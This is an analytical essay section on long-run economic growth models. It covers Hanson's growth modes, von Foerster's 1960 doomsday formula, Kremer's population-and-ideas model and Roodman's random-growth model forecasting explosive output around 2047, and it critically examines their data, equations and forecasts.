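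Many activities grow faster than the economy around them, but they nearly always slow down once they are large enough for the rest of the economy to limit them. Very rarely, according to Hanson, an activity changes the economy so deeply that it keeps growing at its own speed even after it dominates. A new growth mode could therefore exist on a small scale for a long time before it visibly affected world growth. Farming fits this description, since farming populations seem to have grown for several thousand years before they became a large part of humanity.

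Hanson looked for something that was already growing at an industrial pace before the Industrial Revolution, and suggested science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Other measures of scientific activity doubled every 10 to 20 years. He guessed that what was essentially new about industry might be the way knowledge spread, through networks of specialists instead of from neighbour to neighbour. The evidence is weak, as he acknowledged, because many things grow quickly when they are new and a match within a range of 6 to 15 years is easy to find.

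Hanson's simplest explanation for why people did not adopt the faster mode earlier was that a mode may need an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. A village, for example, cannot support a specialist journal. In another version, a larger economy tries more new ways of growing and so has more chances to find a faster one. Either way, transitions would tend to come when the economy reached a certain scale, so it would make sense to measure the length of an era in doublings of output instead of years.

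### How fast the next mode would be

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next transition will shorten the doubling time by a factor similar to those of past transitions. He expressed each past change as the number of times the doubling time had halved. In the CES model, for example, the doubling time fell from 909 years under farming to 6.3 years under industry, a 144-fold reduction, or about 7.2 halvings. Another 144-fold reduction would shorten it from 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, to about 2.3 weeks.

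As a further case, he added the evolution of animal brains before humans. The largest animal brain had doubled in size about every 34 million years since animals became common in the fossil record, some 550 million years ago. The table applies each past change to the present industrial mode, whose doubling time is 6.3 years in the CES model and 15 years in the sum.

| Model | Past transition | Approximate speed-up | Halvings of doubling time | Next doubling time |
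|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES | Brain growth to foraging | 150-fold | 7.3 | 2.1 weeks |
| CES | Foraging to farming | 250-fold | 7.9 | 1.3 weeks |
| CES | Farming to industry | 140-fold | 7.2 | 2.3 weeks |
| Sum | Brain growth to foraging | 150-fold | 7.2 | 0.1 years |
| Sum | Foraging to farming | 270-fold | 8.1 | 0.05 years |
| Sum | Farming to 58-year term | 15-fold | 3.9 | 1 year |
| Sum | 58-year term to industry | 4-fold | 1.9 | 4 years |

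The two models give very different ranges, mostly because they count the Industrial Revolution differently. The CES model treats it as one very large jump, while the sum splits it into two smaller ones. If the next transition is like either of the smaller jumps, output will double every one to four years. Doubling every four years means growth of about 19% a year, extraordinary by past standards but below the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth. Doubling every two weeks would make the economy tens of millions of times larger within a year.

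Hanson's public statements have varied accordingly. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, which announced the work to an email list in June 1998, he gave a range of one month to four years, much like the range from the sum. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), he described an industrial mode still approaching a doubling time of six years, about 150 times faster than farming.

In his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that growth had sped up by between 60 and 250 times at each past transition, so an economy doubling every 15 years would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". The lower factor comes from dividing farming's doubling time of 900 years by 15, which treats the Industrial Revolution as one jump that is already complete. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks to three months. His "week to a month" fits better with the CES model's starting doubling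 time of about six years, which gives nine days to five and a half weeks.

Hanson also worked out how such a transition might look to people living through it. In one illustration, the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks and combines with industry as gradually as industry combined with farming. Its first noticeable effect comes in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value, for example from 4% to 4.24%. By 2047, only six years later, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had in the two million years before 2040.

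He called the forecasts "fantastic", but pointed out that correct forecasts of farming and industry would have seemed just as fantastic to people living before those changes. He noted that computer hardware performance had doubled every one to two years for decades, and thought machines that could replace most human labour were a plausible cause of the next transition.

### When the next mode would arrive

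To estimate a date, Hanson assumed that the industrial era would involve about as much growth as an earlier era had. He measured that growth both by how much a mode increased world output compared with what the earlier modes would have produced without it, and by how many times the mode's own term doubled while the mode was dominant.

| Model and measure | If like farming | If like foraging | If like the 58-year term | If like brain growth |
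|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, increase in output | 2032 | 2066 | 1963 | 2162 |
| CES, increase in output | 1976 | 1996 | none | 2072 |
| CES, doublings of the mode's own term | 2067 | 2075 | none | 2120 |

The dates in the last row follow from assuming that industry doubles as many times as an earlier growth era did. In the CES model, farming was dominant from 4856 BC to 2020, long enough for 7.6 doublings at 909 years each. If industry also doubles 7.6 times, at 6.3 years each, its era lasts about 48 years and ends around 2067. Using foraging's 8.9 doublings instead gives a date around 2075, and using the 16 doublings of brain size gives 2120.

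Three of the ten dates had already passed when Hanson wrote, and no new mode had appeared. On the CES model's first measure, output had doubled more than 9.2 times under industry by 2000, compared with 7.6 times under farming and 8.9 under foraging. The next transition was therefore late, even though industry had not fully arrived according to the same model. Hanson turned to the measure that gives 2067 and 2075 only after reporting this result. That measure is defensible, but a method is hard to prove wrong if its user can choose between measures after seeing the results.

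The later dates also depend on the estimate that industry becomes dominant in 2020. With data only up to 1900, the model's estimate was about 2060. The same calculation would then have moved the next transition about four decades later, to around 2110.

By 2008, Hanson counted nine doublings for the foraging era, seven for farming and ten so far for industry. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the next transition therefore seemed overdue, or would come by around 2075 if the industrial era lasted as many doublings as the era of brain growth.

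### How much two or three cases can show

The obvious weakness of these forecasts is that only two transitions between growth modes have happened. In the CES model, the two transitions had speed-ups of roughly 250-fold and 140-fold. These are close on a logarithmic scale, and Hanson remarked on how precise an estimate they gave. But two similar numbers don't show how much transitions vary, and the next speed-up could fall well outside that range.

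The similarity also depends on which data are used. Deevey's figures, which Hanson discarded, give late foragers a doubling time of about 22,000 years. Farming would then have sped up growth only 24-fold, and a 24-fold speed-up of the 6.3-year industrial mode gives a next doubling time of about three months instead of nine days. That would still be extremely fast, so even on Hanson's assumptions, the record supports a large jump, but its size is very uncertain.

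Adding the era of brain growth helps less than it seems to. Hanson acknowledged that the size of the largest brain is not economic output. Many things grew over the history of animal life, and he chose brain size because human economies needed an animal with hands and a large brain. He calculated its growth by combining two trends, a doubling of the largest animal's mass about every 70 million years and a doubling of brain size relative to body size about every 50 million. If he had used body mass alone, the era would have had 8 doublings instead of 16, and the date based on it would have moved from 2120 to about 2070. In his 2008 article he suggested the growth of the universe as a possible earlier era, where the choice of what to measure is even freer.

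Stuart Armstrong, in *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* (2012), objected that Hanson's model includes no causes. He imagined plausible changes to history and checked whether the forecast still made sense. Farming might have come much earlier if more wild species had been easy to domesticate, and industry might have begun in ancient Greece. Either change would alter the model's numbers, and so its forecast, without any obvious effect on how hard it is to build a thinking machine. If people had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easier to preserve and copy, and machine minds could have arrived decades earlier with no change in the numbers.

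A commenter replied that moving the Industrial Revolution to ancient Greece would hardly affect the forecast. The arithmetic supports this, since starting the industrial era 2,000 years earlier would leave farming with about 2.2 fewer doublings and shorten the predicted industrial era by only 14 years. Armstrong's example of easier brains is harder to answer. If the next mode depends on a particular technology, its date should depend on how difficult that technology is to develop, which the lengths of past eras don't measure. Hanson's idea of a minimum scale is a partial reply, because a larger economy makes more attempts at everything, but he did not show that the required scale should rise by a similar factor each time.

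Cold Takes sees no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern in timing or speed, but considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do. Two cases can't support a much stronger conclusion.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that if all transitions are similar, the change from foraging to farming should have been about as smooth as the change from farming to industry. Growth should then have accelerated gradually from around 100,000 years ago to 5,000 years ago, without the sudden revolution in human behaviour that many archaeologists had placed about 50,000 years ago. He cited as evidence finds of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites.

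These finds suggest that some skills developed slowly, but they don't measure population or output. The prediction also conflicts with his own CES model, in which the farming transition was sharp and most of the change in growth took about 2,400 years. If the transition took 95,000 years, the fitted power of 2.4 is wrong, and so is the contrast between substitutes and complements that he based on it.

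### Industry's dominance in 2020

The CES model's strangest result is that the industrial mode overtakes the old one only in 2020. Most people would date that change to the nineteenth century, or the early twentieth at the latest. Hanson recognised the difficulty. If the model's date is right, much of the economy outside farming, including most twentieth-century factories and offices, must belong to the old mode.

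The two terms in the formula are equal in 2019, the point at which the growth rate is halfway between the farming rate and the industrial rate. This does not mean that farming still produced half of world output, because the terms are not sectors whose output adds up to the total. With a power as low as 0.094, total output at that point is about 1,600 times as large as either term. This removes the apparent absurdity of the date, but it also makes it hard to say what the "farming" and "industry" terms stand for in the real economy.

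Defenders of growth modes have a better answer, which is that the Industrial Revolution reached different countries at different times. It began in Britain and the Netherlands, spread to the rest of Europe and to European settler countries, and then reached Japan and others. Each country may have passed fairly quickly from one growth rate to another. In the world total, those separate changes look like a single slow transition, and a formula with only one date for industry will put that date too late.

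The uneven spread of industry must explain some of the slowness, since poor countries were still industrialising in the late twentieth century. But it does not explain the 6.3-year doubling time, which means growth of almost 12% a year. If the industrial mode grew at that rate, the first countries to industrialise should have reached that rate first. Britain's economy grew by only about 2% a year in the nineteenth century, and no country at the technological frontier has come close to 12% since. Even Japan grew more slowly than that while it was catching up after 1950.

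Under this defence, industry can therefore still be a distinct mode, but Hanson's estimate of its speed must be wrong. If industry's doubling time is more like 20 years, the transition from farming was a 45-fold speed-up. Another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of about five months, and one as large as the 250-fold transition to farming would give about one month. The forecast of one or two weeks depends on an industrial growth rate that no leading economy has ever had.

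Garfinkel raised a related objection in the discussion of his essay. He called Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to continuous acceleration. But he saw no particular reason why a transition should look like a combination of two exponentials, especially for the whole world, where the pace depends on how new methods spread between countries. He was also not convinced that growth within each earlier era was steady. He thought it had more likely been irregular, with a rough upper limit that rose from one era to the next. This view still divides history into separate eras, but without the precise growth rates that the extrapolation relies on.

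### The missing theory and the modes after the next

In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but he complained that he had seen no compact theory that would produce them. He meant a theory made of one or a few differential equations, which describe how the current state of an economy determines its next change. The solutions would have to grow steadily for a long time and then jump to a faster rate.

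Hanson's formula does not do this. It describes output as a function of the date, and the number of modes and their speeds come from fitting the data. Nothing in it makes industry appear once farming reaches a certain size. His suggestion about minimum scale could be the start of such a theory, but he did not turn it into equations that would give the size of the next jump. Without them, the regularity in past jumps is the only reason to expect another of the same size.

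Roodman also observed that if the regularity holds, there is no reason for it to stop after one more transition. If each mode is 150 times faster than the last and lasts for eight doublings, the mode after industry doubles output every 15 days and lasts about four months. The next doubles output every two and a half hours and lasts less than a day. The one after that doubles it every minute and lasts about eight minutes. The modes shorten so quickly that output goes to infinity at a definite date, as it does on a hyperbolic curve.

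Hanson also expected the series to end, with growth running into fundamental physical limits at most a few decades after the next transition. Even a comparatively slow mode, with a doubling time of two years, would go through twenty doublings, more than any earlier mode, in only forty years. Steady growth modes and continuous acceleration are different descriptions of the past, but extrapolating either one leads to a forecast of growth far faster than today's, up to some limit that neither can identify.

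## The view that growth speeds up as the economy gets larger

The main alternative to Hanson's formula makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy rather than the date, so one rule covers foragers, farmers and factory workers. On this view, growth was slow in the distant past because there were so few people to think of improvements. Such a rule is easy to fit to the data, but a good fit doesn't explain why the rule would hold. Kremer tried to explain that in 1993.

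### The growth equation

In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman wrote the rule more or less as

g = s · y^B

Here y is the size of the economy or population, and g is its yearly growth rate as a fraction. The constant s sets the overall speed, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If B is 0, y^B is always 1, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, growth is hyperbolic in the strict sense. If B is 0.55, each doubling in size raises the growth rate by about 46%.

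To see where this leads, write the growth rate as (dy/dt)/y, so that dy/dt = s · y^(1+B). For any B above 0, integrating from today's size y₀ gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − B · s · t

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero after 1/(B · g₀) years, where g₀ is today's growth rate. At that point y^(−B) is zero, so y is infinite. Any B above 0 therefore makes y infinite at a finite date.

The doubling times give the same result without calculus. Each doubling in size makes growth 2^B times as fast, so the next doubling takes only 2^(−B) times as long. If the doubling that starts today takes D years, all the doublings together take D × (1 + 2^(−B) + 2^(−2B) + …), which adds up to

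time left = D / (1 − 2^(−B))

The time left is twice the current doubling time when B is 1, and about 3.2 times the current doubling time when B is 0.55. In the table, each economy's first doubling takes 20 years.

| B | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in years | Time until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | never |
| 0.1 | 93% | 20, 18.7, 17.4, 16.2, 15.2 | 300 years |
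| 0.55 | 68% | 20, 13.7, 9.3, 6.4, 4.4 | 63 years |
| 1 | 50% | 20, 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 40 years |

D is the actual doubling time, which is shorter than the rule of 70 suggests because growth speeds up along the way. If B is 1, an economy that starts out growing at 3% a year doubles in 17 years instead of 23.

Roodman argued that the important question is whether B is above 0, since any positive value leads to a singularity, and Garfinkel agreed. They are right mathematically, but a forecaster also needs to know how large B is, because with B equal to 0.1, growth would look almost exponential for a century. The published estimates are much higher, at close to 1 for population and about 0.55 (Roodman's estimate) for output since 10,000 BC.

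### Von Foerster's doomsday formula

The best-known use of this equation is in *Doomsday*, a paper by the physicist Heinz von Foerster with Mora and Amiot, published in *Science* in November 1960. *Doomsday* begins with the usual model of animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so the population grows more slowly as it gets larger and eventually levels off.

They argued that people might do the opposite because people can communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature. More people might then mean better protection from natural hazards and better living conditions. They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises as a power of the population. This is the growth equation with B written as 1/k.

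To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent of 0.990 means that B is about 1.01, so growth was almost exactly proportional to population. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

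The formula reaches infinity when t is 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster's paper gave an error range of 5.5 years either way, from the middle of 2021 to the spring of 2032, so the data were too imprecise to identify a particular day.

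Von Foerster and colleagues nevertheless wrote as if the date were fairly secure. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the population evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also said they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. But that 4% is a share of the years covered, and on a hyperbolic curve those last years contain infinitely many doublings. A stable estimate of the date is also weak evidence that growth will stay on the curve.

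They also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gave a population of about 200,000 a million years ago, not far from the 125,000 in Kremer's table, but it put the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The paper used the close fit to tease both sides of the overpopulation debate. It said the pessimists were wrong to expect famine, because for two thousand years people had always found the technology to feed themselves. Instead, it predicted that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death". It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep births equal to deaths. In 1960 that meant halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family.

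### How the forecast turned out

The formula seemed to do well for three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern wrote in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that its predictions looked remarkably accurate until around 1993, when world population began to fall behind them. The mathematician Brad Willms placed the change slightly later, writing in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the date.

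The table compares the published formula with the populations in Kremer's table. The 2000 population is De Long's projection, and the 2026 population comes from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). Growth rates are yearly averages over the following decade.

| Year | Formula, billions | Population, billions | Growth in formula | Growth in population |
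|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.3 | | |
| 2026 | about 200 in January | 8.3 in October | | |

The rule that growth rises with population had already stopped working in the 1970s, well before the formula's population totals went wrong. In the 1960s, population grew faster than the formula predicted, and by 1970 there were about 13% more people than it gave. Growth then slowed while the formula's predicted growth kept accelerating, but the predicted total didn't catch up with the actual population until the mid-1990s. The formula seemed accurate over those years partly because it first predicted too little growth and then too much, and the two errors cancelled out.

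After that, the gap widened quickly. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculated that the formula's doubling time was about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Meanwhile, the birth rate fell to slightly less than half its 1960 level, about the cut that the original paper had called for, although no one built a peoplo-stat. As Cohen told Gibbs, the formula left out the possibility that people would choose to have fewer children.

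Von Foerster may not have meant this as a serious prediction. Javier Birchenall marked the date in *Science* with *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026), which credited von Foerster's paper with a modelling innovation and traced its early successes and eventual failure. Luis Rocha replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the prediction had been tongue-in-cheek. According to Rocha, who had discussed the paper with him, von Foerster wanted to show that past trends are a hopeless guide to a system that can regulate itself, and to urge people to limit population before nature did.

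An acquaintance quoted in *Ingenious* (2020), a University of Illinois alumni profile, similarly called von Foerster a performer. He had done magic tricks when he was young, and he liked to lead an audience toward one conclusion and then reach another.

The paper can clearly be read as a plea for population control. It is harder to find a broader lesson about self-regulating systems in it, and the boast about Charlemagne and Napoleon counts against that reading. Either way, the equation fitted two thousand years of estimates but failed within about fifteen years because it did not account for why people have children.

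### Kremer's model of ideas and population

Kremer noted that von Foerster and his co-authors were "electrical engineers, not economists" and had simply assumed their equation. He derived the same equation from assumptions about inventions, farmland and family size.

1. Everyone can use an idea at once. A field can feed only so many people, but any number of farmers can copy a better plough. Economists call this property nonrivalry. Because of it, an invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million.
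2. More people find more ideas. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. The growth rate of technology, A, is then r · p, where p is population and r is research productivity per person.
3. Land is limited. Output is A · p^α, where α is less than 1, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is A / p^(1−α).
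4. Population absorbs the gain. As Malthus argued, numbers rise until income per person is back at its old level. This happens when p^(1−α) has risen by as much as A, so population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.
5. Putting these steps together, the growth rate of population is r/(1−α) × p.

This is the growth equation with B equal to 1, and it holds for output as well as population.

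The loop between population and technology, or ideas feedback, requires both that more people improve technology faster and that people have more children when they are better off. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would grow at a constant exponential rate. If people had no more children when they were better off, new ideas would raise incomes but would not add inventors.

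The model applies to the world, or to any region whose people share technology, but not to individual countries. Kremer's example was Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was far richer. Belgium had invented little of the technology it used, but it had the education and institutions to use what others had invented.

The assumption that technology grows in exact proportion to population is convenient but arbitrary. Kremer therefore also considered a more general rule, building on work by Charles Jones, in which the yearly improvement in technology is

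dA/dt = r · p^ψ · A^φ

The power ψ (psi) allows for the effects of a crowd, such as inventors who help each other or duplicate each other's work. The power φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects the search for more. If φ is 1, the same number of people always improve technology by the same percentage. If φ is 0, they add a fixed amount each year, which is a smaller percentage each time. Combined with the Malthusian step, this gives

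B = ψ − (1 − α)(1 − φ)

If ψ is 1, φ is 0 and α is two-thirds, B is still two-thirds. Growth can therefore keep accelerating even if improvements become much harder to find, because better technology keeps increasing the number of people looking for them.

Kremer also considered whether technology could have accelerated independently of population. That would require φ to be about 4. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, so with φ at 4 its growth rate should have risen eightfold, which did not happen. He acknowledged that φ might have been 4 for most of history and fallen recently, but thought this far-fetched.

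In Kremer's full model, population takes time to respond to new technology, so income gradually rises above its old level as technology improves faster. Kremer assumed that people have fewer children once they are rich enough, so population growth then starts to fall. The model therefore does not end in an infinite population, as von Foerster's formula does.

### What the regressions found

If the simple model is right, a graph of population growth against population should be a straight line through zero. Kremer tested this with the estimates in his table. He measured growth in percent a year and population in billions, so a coefficient of 0.5 means that each extra billion people was associated with an extra half a percentage point of annual growth. The figures in brackets are standard errors.

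| Data used | Coefficient on population | Intercept | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 37 periods since 1 million BC | 0.524 (0.026) | −0.002 (0.036) | 92% |
| The 27 periods since 200 BC | 0.537 (0.033) | −0.032 (0.054) | 91% |
| All periods, longer ones weighted more | 0.504 (0.037) | 0.0004 (0.001) | 62% |
| Since 200 BC, longer ones weighted more | 0.548 (0.038) | −0.057 (0.025) | 79% |
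| 11 periods of about 200 years | 1.11 (0.155) | −0.190 (0.060) | 85% |

The coefficient is far from zero in every version. It is larger in the last row because population growth speeds up a lot within two centuries, so the average rate over the period is well above the rate at its start. The first three intercepts are indistinguishable from zero, as the model requires, but the last two are not. Regressions using other compilers' population figures gave coefficients between 0.50 and 0.82, and separate regressions for Europe, China and India also showed faster growth at higher populations.

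Kremer then estimated B from the data instead of fixing it at 1. The estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1960. He recommended treating these estimates with caution, since a wide range of values fitted the data almost equally well.

Two things can both rise without one explaining the other well. The calendar year, for example, has almost no power to explain population growth, because the year advances steadily while growth accelerated. But the regressions depend heavily on the last two centuries, when both population and growth were far higher than before. The next table compares the growth in Kremer's data with what growth would have been if it were strictly proportional to population, using the coefficient of 0.524 from the first regression.

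| Start of period | Population, millions | Growth if proportional | Growth in Kremer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.003% | 0.034% |
| 3000 BC | 14 | 0.007% | 0.066% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.026% | 0.139% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.089% | 0.056% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.139% | 0.189% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.223% | 0.249% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.472% | 0.575% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |

The rule works well from 1500 onward, but for 5000 BC and 3000 BC it gives about a tenth of the growth in the data. These errors are invisible on an ordinary graph because both growth rates are so close to zero, but they matter when asking whether one rule covers the whole of history.

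Kremer saw some of this, reporting signs of a higher intercept before 200 BC and suggesting that the settlement of new land and biological evolution might have added to early growth. He also defended the rule for the time before industry. Average growth was below 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until AD 1, and 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600. Growth did speed up, but the last increase depends on the population of AD 1, which is very uncertain.

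Garfinkel concluded that the main regressions only show that population growth has increased, which everyone already knew. Roodman thought this was too harsh, because Kremer had also checked whether the errors looked random. If the model has the wrong shape, errors in neighbouring periods tend to have the same sign. The standard test for this, the Durbin–Watson statistic, is close to 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated and lower when they resemble each other. It was 1.10 in the first regression and 0.84 in the weighted version. Kremer suggested that a change in the relationship around 200 BC might explain the low values. Roodman is right that the checks make the regressions more informative than a simple upward trend, but the results of the checks are not very reassuring.

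### Regions separated by rising seas

Kremer's other test does not depend on the Industrial Revolution. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. For more than ten thousand years, people in the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island had almost no contact. If all these regions started with similar technology and equally dense populations, the larger ones had more people and should have made faster progress.

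The table gives Kremer's figures for about 1500, just after Columbus renewed contact. The last column shows the density his model predicts.

| Region | Land, million km² | Population, millions | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

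Technology followed the same order. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which Kremer put at about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

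If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island. Those odds assume that nothing else varied with land area, but a large landmass probably also has more kinds of wild plants and animals that people can domesticate, which Ashraf and Galor linked to early farming. Much of Australia is also desert. Five regions are too few to separate the effect of more inventors from the effect of better crops and climate.

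The predicted densities are a more demanding test. Kremer assumed that every region started with 0.03 people per square kilometre and land of equal quality, then chose the model's speed to match the Old World. At that speed, the model correctly predicts that population density barely changed in Tasmania and Australia in over eleven thousand years, although Australia is more than a hundred times larger than Tasmania. But it predicts less than a sixth of the actual density of the Americas.

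It also needs growth to speed up implausibly fast as population rises. To match the Old World, each additional billion people must add 3.35 percentage points to yearly growth, more than six times the effect in the regressions. With an effect that large, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have reached infinity in the 1570s. Kremer suggested several possible causes, including starting with too small a population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as part of a single Old World. When he started with 10 million people and treated sub-Saharan Africa separately, the prediction for the Americas rose to about 0.2 people per square kilometre, much closer to the actual 0.36.

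The comparison is good evidence that isolation and small populations hold technology back. The loss of skills in Tasmania is especially hard to explain if population doesn't matter. But the comparison is weak evidence for hyperbolic growth, because the regions would have ranked in the same order in 1500 if each had grown at its own constant rate, with larger regions growing faster.

### Garfinkel's objections to the model

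Garfinkel doubted the data and also criticized the model itself. He argued that its prediction depends on how researchers estimate a key parameter, and he found that with more recent data the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth.

The formula for B shows how this could happen. If ψ is 1 and α is two-thirds, so that land's share of income is one-third, B is zero when φ is −2. Each doubling of technology would then cut the percentage improvement from a given number of people to an eighth of what it was. The growing number of inventors would exactly offset this, so population would grow exponentially.

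How serious this is depends on land's share of income. Kremer called one-third a generous estimate. In a version of the model that includes capital, such as tools and buildings, he used a land share of 0.1, and φ would then have to be −9 to stop the acceleration. Defenders of the model can also fairly argue that a value of φ measured in modern research may not apply to ancient farmers. But if φ has changed over time, the model is no longer one rule with fixed numbers for all of history.

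Garfinkel also objected that the model gives innovation too large a role in growth before industry. Based on some reading about the history of agriculture, he thought this growth came mainly from clearing new land, spreading and gradually improving crops and animals, accumulating farm capital such as draught animals, and small improvements that farmers discovered through practice. It didn't seem enough to him to say that growth was faster in 1950 than in 10,000 BC mainly because more people were having ideas.

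He illustrated this with a thought experiment that he admitted was unfair. He imagined a larger Earth in 10,000 BC with as many foragers as there are people today. If the easiest discoveries come first, the model implies that these foragers would soon innovate faster than modern societies do, even without writing, schools or laboratories.

Roodman replied that economists use "technology" for anything that lets a society produce more from the same resources, including institutions and culture. A larger population might also improve institutions and culture faster, since it contains more societies that try different arrangements and copy what works. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in the same discussion that the process need not be mysterious, because people in nearly all industries learn by doing, talk to each other and improve on what they inherited.

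These replies answer part of the complaint. Better crops and farming methods are ideas in Kremer's sense, even if no one thought of them as inventions, and they spread from one region to another, as we would expect of nonrival ideas. Clearing land, however, can support more people without any new idea. And if technology is defined broadly enough to include laws, schools and attitudes to trade, the claim that technology grows in proportion to population is much harder to test.

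Kremer expected research productivity to vary with political and economic institutions, and hoped the variations would average out over long periods. His data showed a break in 1800 when he left out the years after 1960. He thought it plausible that people had become more productive inventors around that time, or that several related inventions had appeared together. If so, the ideas feedback operated before industrialization, but the Industrial Revolution was more than a continuation of the same trend.

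## A random-growth model tested against twelve thousand years

Von Foerster and Kremer both fitted smooth rules to history and treated whatever did not fit as error. But if growth depends on the size of the economy, a plague or a lucky invention also changes all later growth. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a model of world output that includes these lasting effects. He hoped that adding chance would also soften the forecast of infinite output from inevitable to possible, but his preferred version makes it nearly certain, with a median date of 2047.

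### How a random growth path works

The model starts from the growth equation, in which the growth rate rises as a power, B, of output. Roodman added a constant rate of loss, because tools wear out and people forget skills, and a random push up or down at every moment. Over a very short time dt, the rule is

change in Y = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) · dt + σ · Y^(1+B/2) · dW

Here Y is output, s sets the overall speed of growth, δ is the rate of loss (a negative number), and σ sets the size of the random pushes. dW is a random number that averages zero. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from output in 10,000 BC, gives one possible history, or random growth path, and repeating the process with new random numbers gives another.

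If an epidemic cuts output by a fifth, an economy growing exponentially continues at its old percentage rate and stays a fifth smaller than it would have been. If B is 0.55, the growth rate also falls by about 12%, so the economy keeps falling further behind. An early invention has the opposite effect. When Roodman plotted twenty paths from the same starting point, one reached infinity by 3000 BC and others had not done so by AD 5000.

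The method also handles gaps of different lengths in the data. The first two output figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. Kremer's regressions include one random error for each gap, whatever its length. But a rule for five-year growth, applied twice, does not give the same range of outcomes as a similar rule for ten-year growth, because a shock in the first five years alters growth in the next five. Roodman avoided this problem by making the time steps infinitely short, using stochastic calculus, which financial economists use to price stock options. One rule then gives the probability of any level of output after any number of years. He chose the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the actual figures most probable, each given the one before.

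To compare the methods, Roodman simulated many histories with B set to 0.552, then estimated B with each method. His method's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for a regression like Kremer's. His method was bound to do well on histories his own model had produced, but the difference in precision is large.

He chose the form of the random term because it makes the probabilities easy to calculate, and he acknowledged that it might misjudge how random history was. For recent decades, it seems to overstate the randomness. His published estimates imply that, at 2019's level of output, random shocks over a year have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. In his data, yearly growth from 2000 to 2019 stayed between −0.7% and 5.8%. Because the model allows for so much noise, a decade or two of unusual growth would be unlikely to contradict it.

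### The fit and the date of 2047

Roodman assembled his own output series, mostly from McEvedy and Jones's atlas and Maddison's estimates, and did not include De Long's allowance for new goods. He gave the oldest figures about a third as much weight as the modern ones because they are so uncertain. His preferred fit runs from 10,000 BC to 2019 and uses only one figure per decade after 1950, plus 2019.

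The model's estimate of B, the exponent that relates the growth rate to the level of output, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time output becomes about 3.5 times as large. Starting from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the possible paths, and the 95% range for that median year is 2031 to 2063. The chance that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69.

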